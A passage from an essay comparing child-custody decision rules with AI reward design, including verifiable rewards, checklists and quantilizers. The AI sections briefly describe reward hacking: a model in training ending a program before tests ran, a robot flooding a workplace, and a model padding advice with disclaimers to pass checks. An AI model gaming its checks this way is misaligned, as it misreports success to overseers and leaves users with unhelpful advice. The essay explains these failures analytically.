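The judge will therefore decide the case using a proxy for the child's best interests, even if they never name it.

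Scott and Emery explain that the idea of verifiability comes from the study of contracts. A builder and a customer may both know that the work was careless, but a court that later hears the case may have no way to tell. It can more easily establish whether the builder finished by the agreed date.

The argument also needs the premise that the court decides on grounds that concern the child. Neither a judge who drew lots nor one who approved whatever the parents agreed on would be using a proxy. The second premise is too strong for some cases, since medical records can prove that a parent injured a child. With these limits, the argument works for parents A and B, who are both fit and can't agree, but it doesn't show that the proxy has to be a single number.

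### Weighing everything

Defenders of case-by-case judgment want courts to consider much more than a number. Dale (2022), in *Still the One*, argues that judges should consider parents on the merits of their parenting and their relationship with the child. A presumption replaces that inquiry with a generalisation about families. Dale quotes the US Supreme Court's decision in *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), which rejected a presumption against unmarried fathers: "Procedure by presumption is always cheaper and easier than individualized determination." The Court thought such a procedure could also override important interests of both parent and child.

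Dale argues against the presumption that children should spend equal time with each parent, but the defence also suggests a reply to the argument that a proxy is unavoidable. Someone could say that a judge who weighs twelve factors is estimating the child's interests from all of them together, using the factors as evidence rather than as a proxy.

This is a fair description of a good judge with good evidence. Several imperfect signs can be more accurate together than one alone, because their errors partly cancel. But the errors cancel well only if they are independent, and in a custody trial much of the evidence comes from two people who are fighting each other. By the formula given earlier for panels of judges, ten equally reliable signs whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are together only as accurate as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent signs.

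The judge must also decide how much each sign matters, and may rely on an undeclared proxy in doing so. *Prioritizing Past Caretaking in Child-Custody Decisionmaking* (Bartlett, 2014) gives examples. One New York court counted it in a father's favour that he lived with his parents for financial reasons. Another counted the same choice against a mother, as a sign of irresponsibility, and two appeal judges took part in both decisions. In Florida, a mother who had provided most of the care lost custody partly because the father had taken his sons on "numerous hunting and fishing trips".

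Bartlett deliberately chose unusual cases and says courts tend to favour the parent who did most of the caretaking. The examples therefore show what the standard permits, but not how often such outcomes occur. They also show that a long list of factors doesn't stop one odd fact from deciding a case. Whether the list is better than a single declared proxy depends on how much reliable information judges can get about a family's private life.

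### The approximation rule

Elizabeth Scott proposed such a proxy, the approximation rule, in *Pluralism, Parental Preference, and Child Custody* (1992). The rule divides a child's time between the parents in proportion to each parent's past caretaking. The American Law Institute (ALI), an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics that recommends legal reforms, adopted a version in 2000 and published it in *Principles of the Law of Family Dissolution* (2002).

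The ALI's version covers parents who can't agree on a division. It defines caretaking by tasks, such as feeding the child, managing bedtime, nursing the child through illness, arranging schooling and medical care, and supervising chores. A court can depart from the proportions in order to:

- give each parent some reasonable time with the child, even one who did little of the care;
- respect an older child's firm and reasonable preference;
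- keep siblings together;
- protect the child when past care clearly doesn't match the child's attachments or the parents' abilities;
- avoid an extremely impractical arrangement, or adapt to a parent's move;
- avoid substantial and almost certain harm.

Separate provisions deal with domestic violence and with a parent who persistently obstructs the other's access to the child.

Bartlett, who helped draft the ALI's custody chapter, gives two main reasons for the rule. Courts are used to finding out what happened in the past, whereas the best-interests standard requires them to predict the future. Past care also tends to go with things that matter to the child, including emotional bonds, parental skill and continuity.

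Scott and Emery explain how a court could check parents' claims about how much care each gave. If one parent had no paid job, the court can reasonably presume that this parent did most of the care. If both worked full time, teachers, doctors, colleagues and babysitters can support or contradict the parents' accounts. These witnesses know who collected the child from school, but few could say which parent was better at comforting them. Under the rule, courts would hear evidence about the quality of care only when one parent accuses the other of being unfit.

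Verifiable evidence can still be misread. Bartlett describes courts that took tasks for granted when mothers did them, gave fathers extra credit for the same tasks, and treated working mothers as neglectful. A fixed list of tasks reduces this bias, but some of the ALI's tasks, such as building a child's self-confidence, are hard to measure in hours.

### What the hours give parents A and B

Parent A's 42 hours a week and parent B's 18 give shares of 70 and 30 per cent. The rule therefore gives parent A 9.8 of the 14 nights in a fortnight and parent B 4.2, or about 10 and 4.

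Suppose the child has asthma, and the original figures left out 10 hours a week that parent B spent sitting up with the child. Parent B's total rises to 28 hours, and parent A's share falls to 60 per cent. The court also has to choose how far back to look. If the parents shared care equally until two years ago, an average over the child's seven years gives parent A only 56 per cent, even on the original figures.

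| What the court counts | Shares, A and B | Nights a fortnight, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Recent daytime care | 70% and 30% | 10 and 4 |
| Recent care, day and night | 60% and 40% | 8 and 6 |
| Daytime care averaged over seven years | 56% and 44% | 8 and 6 |

Parent B therefore gets four nights or six depending on a definition, and no witness can say which definition is right. Someone has to decide whether sitting beside a sleeping child is as valuable as cooking dinner. The rule still requires that value judgment, but it lets a legislature make it in public, before anyone knows which parent it will help.

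A proportional rule such as the approximation rule suits evidence that is roughly right, because small mistakes about the facts matter less. If the court credits parent A with 37 hours instead of 42, the division changes by one night, to about 9 and 5. An older proposal, the primary-caretaker preference, gives custody to whichever parent did more, so a correction from 31 hours against 29 to 29 against 31 would move the child's main home. The approximation rule would give each parent 7 nights in both cases.

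### Fighting over bedtime

The psychologist Richard Warshak, the rule's most persistent critic, thinks it would only give parents something new to fight about. In a passage Bartlett quotes, Warshak says the rule is hard to apply and estimates parents' contributions poorly because it overlooks those that are intangible but significant. He also objects that divorce changes the roles the rule tries to preserve. Psychology Today reports his argument that a mother who spent all day with the children may have to get a job, and a father who was content to delegate their care may want to do more.

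Warshak tested some of these objections in *The Approximation Rule Survey* by asking lawyers and custody evaluators about the last custody trial they had worked on. Respondents believed the rule would have started a dispute over how much time each parent had spent on care. They also said the issues in the trial were the ones the rule treats as exceptions, such as a large gap in parenting ability. If so, the court would still have had to hear most of the same evidence.

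The survey's most important finding is about exceptions, because the rule would decide few trials if exceptions applied in most of them. But the respondents were guessing how a trial would have gone under a different law. The survey also covered only trials, some of which might never have happened if the parents could have predicted a division of 10 and 4 nights. And some respondents were custody evaluators, who would be needed less under the rule.

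Bartlett makes a similar reply to a study of 94 parents whose disputes had led to custody evaluations. Parents like these will fight about something, and Bartlett would rather they fought about facts that a court can establish than about who is the better parent. West Virginia's experience offers some support. In the fourteen years after the state adopted the ALI rule, only three disputes between parents under the rule reached the state's highest court, and Bartlett found those rulings fairly predictable. The low number of appeals is weak evidence, though, because many parents can't afford to appeal however confused the law is.

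The objection about changing roles is harder to answer. Parent A's 42 hours are good evidence of who knows the child's routines, but not of who will be free on weekday afternoons next year. The ALI's exception for impractical arrangements would cover an extreme case, such as a parent who starts working nights. In ordinary cases, the rule assumes that parents will organise their new lives around the old division of care, and some won't be able to.

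The link between hours and attachment is also uncertain. Bartlett notes that one article sympathetic to the rule called for more research on whether direct care strongly predicts secure attachment, and that another criticised the rule for not protecting children whose attachments follow a different pattern. If the link is weak, a court may count the hours accurately and still learn little about the child.

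### A maternal preference in disguise

Fathers' groups have fiercely opposed the approximation rule because mothers usually do more of the care. A typical mother would get 65 per cent of the time under the rule, or about 9 nights a fortnight, based on the 2011 childcare averages that Mnookin cites. Mnookin concedes that someone who looks only at results could call this a maternal preference "in disguise".

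We can test the charge by swapping the parents. If a father had done the 42 hours and a mother the 18, the approximation rule would give the father 10 nights, whereas a maternal preference would still favour the mother. The rule depends on what each parent did, so fathers will get more time as they do more of the care. This is why Mnookin calls it a transitional rule for a period when roles are changing. The rule would also give a typical father about 5 nights a fortnight, compared with 2 under the traditional arrangement of two weekends a month.

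The choice of what to count can still favour one sex. Paid work supports a child too, but the rule gives no credit to a parent who worked long hours so that the other could stay at home. Bartlett cites the criticism that this is unfair to the main earner when a couple divided the roles between them. David Chambers makes another argument about fairness, that a fit father can learn to be as good a primary parent as the mother. Mnookin accepts that this argument has some force, but thinks the mother's experience and the father's inexperience are both relevant to the decision.

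Some feminists have doubts about the rule for a different reason. They want parents to share care equally, and a rule that follows past practice may reinforce the idea that children are a mother's responsibility. Mnookin doubts that custody law has much influence on how couples divide the work while they are together. If that is right, the rule will do little to entrench or change the old roles.

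Mnookin favours the rule but expects the distribution of outcomes to stay much the same. The rule's main benefit would then be a more predictable process.

### Bargaining under vague and clear rules

Predictability matters because most parents never receive a judge's ruling. In a California study by Mnookin and the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby, judges decided only 14 of 933 cases. The other parents reached an arrangement knowing roughly what a court might do. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) describes the result each parent could expect in court as a set of bargaining chips.

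A vague standard weakens the bargaining position of a parent who fears risk. Suppose parent A did 70 per cent of the care, but each parent has an even chance of winning a trial under the best-interests standard. The winner gets the child for 12 nights a fortnight and the loser gets 2, so the average result is 7 nights each. Parent B doesn't mind risk and won't accept fewer than 7. Parent A fears being left with 2 and would rather have 5 nights for certain than go to trial. Any deal that both prefer to a trial will therefore give parent A between 5 and 7 nights, despite parent A's larger share of past care and even though the court favours neither parent.

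Mnookin and Kornhauser call this result "peculiarly ironic and tragic", because most people would expect a good parent to refuse to gamble with the relationship. They add that vague standards probably make negotiating slower and more expensive, because parents need a lawyer to estimate their chances and each side spends time trying to persuade the other that it is too optimistic.

Under the approximation rule, both parents can foresee a split of roughly 10 nights for parent A and 4 for parent B, so parent A no longer has to give up nights out of fear. They can still agree on a different split. If parent B wants 6 nights and parent A would welcome more free time or money, a trade can leave both better off.

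This is a strong argument for a clear rule, but not necessarily for this one. A rule that always gave each parent 7 nights would remove the uncertainty just as well, but would leave parent A with a weaker starting position. So Mnookin and Kornhauser say their analysis gives no easy answer about which custody standard is best. A rule can also be a good starting point for negotiation even if it works badly when a judge imposes it. They thought this was true of joint custody, because parents who end up in court are often the least able to cooperate.

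### Rules, standards and the cost of mistakes

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares clear rules with vague standards. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule usually takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to apply it or predict how it will apply. Rules therefore suit situations that arise often and resemble one another.

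A simple formula captures the comparison. Suppose writing the rule costs F more than writing the standard. In each case, the rule saves c in legal fees, expert reports and court time, but its cruder results cost families an extra e. Over n cases, the rule is the better choice if:

n(c − e) > F

Many couples separate, so n is large, F hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether c is greater than e. If the rule's mistakes outweigh what it saves, the rule is worse however many families it covers.

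Supporters of case-by-case judgment think e is large because families differ so much. Scott and Emery reply that the standard's advantage depends on how well courts use what they learn about each family. If judges can't verify that information or weigh it reliably, hearing more of it won't reduce their mistakes, and e may be close to zero.

Nobody has measured e, and nobody could in indeterminate cases, because they have no single right answer. The rule can still do harm in a clear case, for example by sending a child to a violent parent who used to do most of the care, and the exceptions exist to prevent that. But in the case of parents A and B, the court can't point to a benefit that would justify a longer inquiry. Time counts are therefore easiest to defend in the hard cases, where critics find them most crude.

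### Overnights and child support

American courts use time counts to set child support. According to Dale, guidelines in 34 states adjust the amount by a formula based on parenting time, with varying thresholds. Scott and Emery reported in 2014 that many states treated 120 days a year with each parent as joint custody for this purpose.

Suppose parents A and B live in a state that has that threshold and counts a night as a day. Four nights a fortnight come to 104 a year, which puts parent B below the threshold, and five come to 130, which puts parent B above it. If support falls from $600 to $400 a month at the threshold, the fifth night adds 26 nights a year and saves parent B $2,400 a year, or about $92 for each added night. A judge who hears parent B ask for a fifth night can't easily tell whether parent B wants the time, the money or both. A formula that reduced support gradually would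 remove the jump, but each extra night would still lower the payment.

Dale warns that support orders tied to parenting time are especially open to manipulation, and wants courts to check that requests for more time are sincere. Some evidence suggests that the time children actually spend with each parent differs from the time on paper. Dale cites a California study in which nearly 40 per cent of joint physical custody arrangements drifted towards the child living with the mother. In two Australian samples, 40 and 50 per cent of shared-care arrangements changed within three years, almost all in the same direction.

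Drift would occur if parents asked for nights to reduce their payments and then didn't use them, but it would also occur if a parent changed jobs or the child got tired of moving between homes. More direct evidence points away from the strategic explanation. Mnookin reports that his California study with Maccoby found no sign that fathers who used custody conflict strategically paid less support, at least where the support guidelines were reasonably precise. Parents clearly have an incentive to ask for nights they won't use, but there is little evidence of how often they do.

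Counting overnights is riskier than counting past care because parents negotiate over overnights knowing how each night will affect child support. By contrast, parent A did most of the 42 hours of weekly care before either parent was thinking about a court. A state could reduce the problem by basing support on the nights a child actually spent with each parent over the past year, but parents would then have a reason to keep competing records.

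### Equal time

An equal-time presumption is simpler still, because the court doesn't have to establish who did what in the past. The court starts from 7 nights each and asks whether there is a good reason to depart from that.

Dale describes the law in the three US states that had gone furthest towards equal time by 2022. Kentucky adopted a presumption of equal time in 2018, which a parent can rebut by showing that equal time is probably not best for the child. Arkansas adopted one in 2021, but rebutting it requires clear and convincing evidence, which is much harder to provide. Arizona's statutes require courts to maximise each parent's time, but its courts have held that this is not a presumption of equal time. West Virginia replaced the ALI rule with an equal-time presumption in 2022, and Florida and Missouri enacted presumptions in 2023. At least five states have now adopted one, but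 most have not.

Australia has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2006 reforms created a presumption of equal shared parental responsibility, which covered major decisions about the child, not how many nights the child spent with each parent. Mnookin cites research showing that judges still ordered equal time in only about 3 per cent of the contested cases they decided. Parliament repealed the presumption with effect from May 2024. No part of the United Kingdom presumes equal time. Since 2014 the law of England and Wales has presumed that each parent's involvement will further the child's welfare, without requiring any particular division of time. In October 2025 the government announced that it would repeal that presumption too.

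The research gives equal time only modest support. Dale describes a 2016 analysis of 19 studies in which children in joint custody were better adjusted by 0.109 standard deviations, and by 0.155 when their time was split almost equally. Both differences are small, and they may also reflect which parents choose joint custody, since those parents tend to be richer, live closer together and have less conflict. Fabricius (2019), a psychologist who submitted testimony to Kansas legislators, thinks the evidence supports a presumption of equal time that parents can rebut. By Dale's account, Fabricius thinks this selection of parents explains little, partly because good fathers often can't get more time even when they want it.

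Researchers can't settle this by assigning children to arrangements at random. Even a reliable benefit of 0.155 standard deviations would be an average, and we could infer little from it about a particular family in which one parent had done 70 per cent of the care. People seem to recognise this difference. In a study Bartlett cites, they tended to favour equal time in principle, but not when one parent had done substantially more of the caretaking.

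The burden of proof matters most in hard cases. If neither home is better for the child, neither parent can produce clear and convincing evidence that equal time is wrong. An Arkansas judge who followed the statute strictly would give parents A and B 7 nights each. A legislature that adopts such a presumption therefore chooses the result for nearly every indeterminate case, regardless of the factors it lists.

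### Verifiable rewards

AI developers also have to choose between a crude check and a richer judgment. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each output and typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It might compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on code. DeepSeek used rewards of this kind to train its R1-Zero model, and avoided learned reward models because the model might exploit their mistakes during large-scale training (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Supporters of the approximation rule have a similar reason for preferring hours of care to a judge's impression of warmth.

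How closely a check matches what we want to reward depends on the task. For an equation the match is close, because the right answer is the ground truth, although a policy can reach it by bad reasoning. Tests of code are more clearly a proxy, because code can pass them all and still fail on an untested case. For advice to separating parents, a program can check that the reply states the hours correctly or includes a mediator's phone number, but it can't check most of what makes the advice good.

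A count of past care is tolerable when the parents provided the care before they had much reason to inflate it, the rule has known exceptions, and the count is hard to game. Training on verifiable rewards fails the first condition almost by definition, because the policy produces its outputs after the developer has chosen the reward. A custody court would have the same problem if parents could separate thousands of times and change their routines after every ruling. Developers can partly restore the condition by keeping some checks out of training and using them only on finished models. This protection weakens if they keep choosing whichever model does best on the hidden checks.

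A policy can also game a proxy more easily than a parent can. A parent who wants a larger share of the hours has to spend more time looking after the child, which probably does the child some good, but a policy can raise its score without producing anything of value. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model in training that learned to end a program before all the tests had run. The check was objective, but it measured the wrong thing and counted this as a success.

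Checklists, or rubrics of yes-or-no items, extend this approach to tasks that a program can't check completely. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that turns each instruction into a checklist, then scores replies with a language-model judge and, where possible, a program. The method improved a small model on all five benchmarks in the paper. This is good evidence that checklists help models follow instructions. But users who give instructions have largely said what counts as success, unlike parents who ask where their child should live.

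A yes-or-no item can also look easier to verify than it is. A program can confirm that a reply mentions the child's school, but whether the reply "shows concern for the child" is still the judge's opinion, which is no easier to prove as a yes or no than as a score from 1 to 10.

Exceptions need care in a weighted checklist because minor points can outweigh them. Suppose a checklist for advice to parents has 20 points, 5 of them for responding properly to a report of violence. A reply that ignores the violence but satisfies everything else gets 15. A reply that handles the violence well but loses 6 points for style and completeness gets 14, so training would favour the reply that ignored the violence. Under the ALI rule, violence can override the count of hours instead of being added to it as one more quantity. A checklist can do the same if failing certain items sets the whole reward to zero.

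| Measure | Done before it counted? | Can exceptions override it? | Cost of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past hours of care | Mostly | Yes, by law | High, and the child may benefit |
| Future overnights | No | Yes, if a court reviews them | Moderate |
| Answer to a maths problem | No | Rarely necessary | High, if the checker is sound |
| Tests of computer code | No | Only if someone programs them | Often low |
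| Checklist for advice | No | Only if some items can veto the reward | Often low |

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This gap gives developers a reason to turn open-ended questions into verifiable ones, and they can do so honestly. For example, "How many nights would each of us get under the approximation rule?" has a checkable answer once the parents have said which hours count. A developer can safely reward a model for answering 10 and 4, as long as it states the rule and the hours it used.

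Rewarding 10 and 4 as the answer to "What is best for our child?" would be proxy substitution, because that is a different question. The reward would be just as easy to verify, but the policy would learn to give every family the same rule as if it were a finding about their child. A legislature that adopts the approximation rule has to vote on it in public, and voters can make a later legislature change it, as West Virginia's did. A developer who builds the rule into a reward makes the same choice for families in every state and country where people use the model, and most of those families will never know that anyone made it.

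## Deciding without a best answer: minimum standards, lots and deference

The approximation rule divides the child's time between parents A and B without establishing which home is better. Courts and developers can also stop looking for the best option. They can rule out bad options and accept any of the rest, draw lots, or leave the choice to the people involved.

### Ruling out serious harm

People agree more about what is very bad for a child than about what is best, which is why some custody cases are easy. Paediatric ethicists have built a minimum standard on this agreement for cases in which parents refuse treatment that doctors recommend. In 2004 the American paediatrician Douglas Diekema argued in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* that the best-interests test gives too little guidance in these cases and doesn't match what medical providers do. He proposed a harm threshold instead,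 under which the state may overrule parents only if their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.

In *The harm threshold and Mill's harm principle*, Maggie Taylor (2023) explains that serious harm here means damage to things a person needs for almost any plan of life. Diekema's examples include physical health, emotional stability and freedom from absorbing pain. The threshold is the first of eight conditions for intervening. According to Physicians Insurance's *Ethical Conflict*, the next two are that the harm is imminent and that the refused treatment is necessary to prevent it. *Harm is all you need?* points out that Diekema still accepts best interests as the guide for anyone deciding on a child's behalf. The threshold only determines when outsiders may intervene.

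The clinical ethicist Lynn Gillam calls the range of choices above the threshold the zone of parental discretion. Within it, doctors should tolerate a "good enough" decision even if another would be better for the child. In *Decision-making at the borderline of viability*, Gillam applies the idea to a baby born at 24 weeks whose parents don't want intensive treatment. The consultant has to ask whether the parents' choice would harm the baby, not whether the consultant would make the same choice.

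Many people seem to think that a hard case can have more than one acceptable answer. *Worth living or worth dying?* reports a survey about life-sustaining treatment for disabled children. Depending on the case, between 20 and 52 per cent of respondents thought that both continuing and withdrawing treatment were permissible. Among those who believed the child's life was of benefit, 80 per cent wanted treatment to continue and only 18 per cent would accept either option. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents who accepted both options may have been unsure which was right.

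### Is harm any clearer than best interests?

Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023) give the fullest defence of the older best-interests test in *How should we decide how to treat the child*. They argue that the harm threshold is no more determinate. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, so both tests depend on the same disputed idea, and the threshold also requires deciding when a setback becomes "significant". Dominic Wilkinson, a leading supporter of the threshold, concedes that it may be just as vague as the best-interests test.

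But vagueness and indeterminacy are different faults, and the difference matters for the homes in the earlier examples. Suppose a home is acceptable if its weighted total is at least 5 out of 10, and reasonable weights for closeness range from 0.5 to 0.65.

| Home (closeness, stability) | Range of totals | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A (9, 5) | 7.0 to 7.6 | Yes |
| B (6, 9) | 7.05 to 7.5 | Yes |
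| Violent home (3, 1) | 2.0 to 2.3 | No |
| Close but chaotic home (9.1, 1) | 5.05 to 6.3 | Yes, barely |

If we raise the minimum to 6, the chaotic home passes at some weights and fails at others, so the threshold is vague. The other three results stay the same. We can therefore say clearly whether the homes of parents A and B are both good enough, although we can't say clearly which is better.

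Archard and colleagues' stronger objection is that the threshold doesn't settle who should choose among the acceptable options. Its supporters add a presumption in favour of the parents, but someone could instead add one in favour of the doctors, who would then decide whenever neither treatment was seriously harmful. The usual argument for the parents is that they know the child best and care the most. Archard and colleagues reply that a parent can know everything a child likes and fears without knowing which treatment will work, and that love can cloud a parent's judgment. They also deny that reasonable disagreement is in itself a reason to prefer either side, particularly when the dispute is about a diagnosis rather than values.

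Diekema appealed to John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Taylor argues that Mill used this principle to identify which actions are society's business, and thought intervention was justified only if the person had also breached a duty to someone else. On this reading, a court should ask whether the parents have failed in their duty to the child, and even a moderate harm might justify overruling them.

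English law has kept the best-interests test. In *Yates v Great Ormond Street Hospital*, the parents of a critically ill baby, Charlie Gard, argued that a court could overrule them only to prevent significant harm. The Court of Appeal rejected this and called best interests "the established yardstick". Archard and colleagues add that a harm threshold would force doctors to describe devoted parents as harmful to get a hearing. It might also exclude a child who can no longer benefit from treatment but isn't suffering from it.

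The best-interests and harm-threshold tests may differ less in practice than in theory. *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions* compares England and Wales, which use best interests, with Germany and the Netherlands, which use a harm threshold. Over more than thirty years, courts in these countries authorised proposed life-saving treatment in 30 of 32 cases. In one of the two exceptions, English judges let a mother refuse a liver transplant for her child because of the burdens it would bring. These figures are weak evidence about milder disputes, because refusing life-saving treatment usually fails both tests. *Limits on Parental Discretion in Medical Decision-Making* (Diekema et al., 2024) also concludes that the principles for intervening converge.

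A minimum standard can also miss harm that builds up slowly. *What's in It for the Kid?* (2026) warns that one suboptimal decision may not measurably affect a child, but many together can.

### A reward that stops rising

A developer can apply a minimum standard in training by rewarding every acceptable reply with 1 and every unacceptable reply with 0. Suppose the starting model recommends parent A in 50 per cent of its replies, recommends parent B in 30 per cent, and gives dangerous advice, such as hiding the child from the other parent, in the remaining 20 per cent. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an acceptable reply over a dangerous one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The trained model then recommends parent A 62.5 per cent of the time and parent B 37.5 per cent, and gives dangerous advice about once in 88,000 replies.

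The ratio of A to B is still 5 to 3, whereas a reward model fitted to the 60 to 40 vote would have multiplied the odds of A by about 58. The pass-or-fail reward therefore removes the dangerous advice without teaching the policy that one home is better. Like dropping disputed outputs, it leaves any lean in the starting model unchanged.

This works only if the reward is flat above the minimum. In the tolerant population, 95 per cent of raters accept parent A and 75 per cent accept parent B. If the developer uses those shares as rewards, the gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4. To avoid this, the developer could give a full reward to any reply that at least 70 per cent of raters accept. But a cut-off of 80 per cent would exclude parent B, and the developer can't tell from the ratings which cut-off is right.

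A flat reward doesn't stop a policy from going to extremes either. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) retells a thought experiment about a robot that gets a reward of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The robot may flood the whole workplace to be more certain that the cauldron is full. An AI model could similarly learn to add so many disclaimers that its advice becomes vague. If a clear reply passes the check 95 per cent of the time and a vague one passes 99 per cent, training will favour the vague one. The developer can reduce this problem by making the check more reliable and by failing replies that are too vague to help.

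### Tossing a coin for custody

Homes A and B both pass a minimum standard, so the court still has to choose between them. Elster proposed drawing lots, an idea that began at a seminar in Oslo, where his colleague Karl Moene suggested deciding custody by a coin flip. Elster's main reason was the harm that a long inquiry does to the child, which he called "process damage". He did not include the expense for parents and courts, which would not justify a worse result for the child.

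We can write the argument as a comparison. Let g be how much better one home is for the child, p the chance that a full inquiry identifies it, and h the harm that the inquiry does. A coin finds the better home half the time, so the inquiry is worthwhile only if:

(p − 0.5)g > h

Suppose g is 2 on the ten-point scale and the inquiry harms the child by 0.5. The inquiry is then justified only if the court is right more than 75 per cent of the time. If neither home is better, the inquiry harms the child and brings no benefit. But if one home might be violent, g could be 5, and a court that is right 70 per cent of the time gains 1.0 for the child, more than the harm of 0.5. Elster therefore left aside cases with evidence of neglect, abuse or psychiatric disorder.

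A court could break the tie in other ways, for example by choosing the taller parent. Elster preferred drawing lots because it is simple and works everywhere. If a court rewards a trait that people can change, they waste effort on changing it, and traits they can't change, such as height, may go with advantages they already have.

David Chambers found the proposal callous and called it an evasion of responsibility to children and to justice. Elster replied that parents are entitled to equal concern and respect, which drawing lots gives them, but not to a "fine-tuned evaluation" of their merits. This answers a losing parent's complaint better than it answers Chambers, who was also speaking for the child. The argument that litigation harms the child is a better reply to him, because a court that spares the child a year of litigation is taking some responsibility for the child's welfare.

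Mnookin, too, considered the coin flip in 1975. According to *An Off-Label Use of Parental Rights?* (Buss, 2014), he concluded that society would surely reject it, and conceded that an attentive hearing has some value even if its results are no better than random. But a short hearing might provide most of that value with much less harm to the child.

Tossing a coin doesn't help a parent who fears risk, because it is the same gamble as the trial in the earlier bargaining example, only sooner. It also doesn't take into account parent A's years of care. Elster noted that people have no reason to work towards a position that is assigned at random. The same could be true of parents, though few people look after their children in order to win a custody case.

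Parents who agree to toss a coin know that chance will decide. An AI model that recommends parent A to 60 per cent of families and parent B to the rest is also drawing lots, but each family will think the result is a judgment about their child. A developer who wants a model to pick at random should have it tell the parents that the choice is random.

### Picking at random to limit damage

AI researchers have also proposed random choice for a different purpose, to limit the damage from a flawed reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Jessica Taylor worked, introduced her quantilizer in *New paper* (2015), and the paper itself came out in 2016. A quantilizer ranks ordinary actions by how good they appear and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For advice to parents, a developer could sample 100 replies from an ordinary model, score them with a reward model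 and send one of the best 10 at random, which makes q 0.1.

Let D(a) be the probability of an action under ordinary behaviour and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that the guarantee rests on:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Concentrating on the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely as before. If every action has some hidden cost that is never below zero, we can multiply both sides by that cost and add up over all actions:

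expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of ordinary behaviour / q

Suppose 1 ordinary reply in 100 does serious harm, measured as 100, and the others do none. The expected harm from an ordinary reply is 1. In the worst case, the reward model gives the harmful replies the highest scores. They then make up a tenth of the top-scoring tenth, so the quantilizer's expected harm is 10. A system that always chose the highest-scoring reply would send a harmful one every time, so its expected harm would be 100.

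The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The hidden part of the value is a cost.** Carey extends the result to hidden benefits with a known upper limit. If they have no limit, the quantilizer may give up rare but enormous benefits that ordinary behaviour would have produced, and the guarantee fails.
- **Ordinary behaviour is safe enough to multiply.** Ten times a small cost may be tolerable, but ten times a 1 per cent chance of disaster is not.
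- **The system draws only from ordinary actions.** There is no limit on the cost of an action that ordinary behaviour never includes.
- **The draws don't compound.** If a model quantilizes each of three messages separately with q at 0.1, a particular harmful conversation can become up to 1,000 times as likely. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Under the first three assumptions, no other way of choosing guarantees a better result. Carey shows that without the first assumption, a developer may get a better guarantee by imitating people. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

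Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and a system trained to maximise this leaned until it fell over. In all three games, the maximisers scored well on the flawed reward but badly on the real goal, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game, with q at 0.01, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is therefore too generous.

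Developers more often use best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this can lead to reward hacking if the reward model is accurate only on typical answers, and proposes lowering the scores of unusual ones. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was before. Best-of-10 therefore has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q at 0.1, but the bound weakens as N grows. Developers can implement either method by sampling answers and sorting them. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer without the sampling is harder, and a reply in Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem.

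A quantilizer also doesn't give parents A and B the even chances that Elster had in mind. If half the ordinary replies recommend parent A and the reward model scores all of those slightly higher than the rest, every reply in the top tenth will recommend parent A. The random draw protects the family from strange advice that scores well, but not from a small, systematic preference in the reward model. To get an even draw, the developer would have to group the acceptable replies by what they recommend and give each group the same chance.

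### Leaving the choice to the family

In 1975, Mnookin started from family autonomy, the view that families should have power over children unless the government can justify taking it. Mnookin contrasted this with state paternalism, which gives the state the main responsibility, and with an agnostic approach that has no default. Indeterminacy strengthens the case for autonomy, because if nobody can show that a judge's choice is better for the child, the judge has little reason to override the people who will have to live with the result.

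Autonomy for separated parents mostly means that courts accept the agreements they reach with each other. *Who Knows What Is Best for Children?* argues for honouring such agreements at a time when more and more parents might need a court. Nearly half of first marriages in the United States end within twenty years, and in 2010 about 41 per cent of births were to unmarried parents.

An agreement is also evidence that an arrangement can work, since parents who share care have to cooperate. In Mnookin's California study with Eleanor Maccoby, judges had imposed only four of the 166 joint custody decrees. But some families had adopted joint physical custody after a serious legal conflict, and the researchers thought it unwise for mediators or judges to encourage this. An agreement is much weaker evidence that the arrangement suits the child if the parents agreed because they were tired, frightened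 or short of money.

Buss argues that parents' constitutional rights protect children as well as parents. She distinguishes a best-interests principle, which lawmakers use to design rules, from a best-interests standard, which a judge applies to one child. Lawmakers can follow the principle by keeping judges from applying the standard. After *Stanley v. Illinois*, a state could not take children from a parent who had a real relationship with them unless it first proved the parent unfit, and only then could the court ask what was best for the child. In *Smith v. OFFER* (1977), foster parents wanted a full hearing before officials moved a child who had lived with them for a year or more. The US Supreme Court refused and gave more weight to the birth parents' rights. Buss sees this as a limit on the unreliable, value-laden hearings that Mnookin had warned about.

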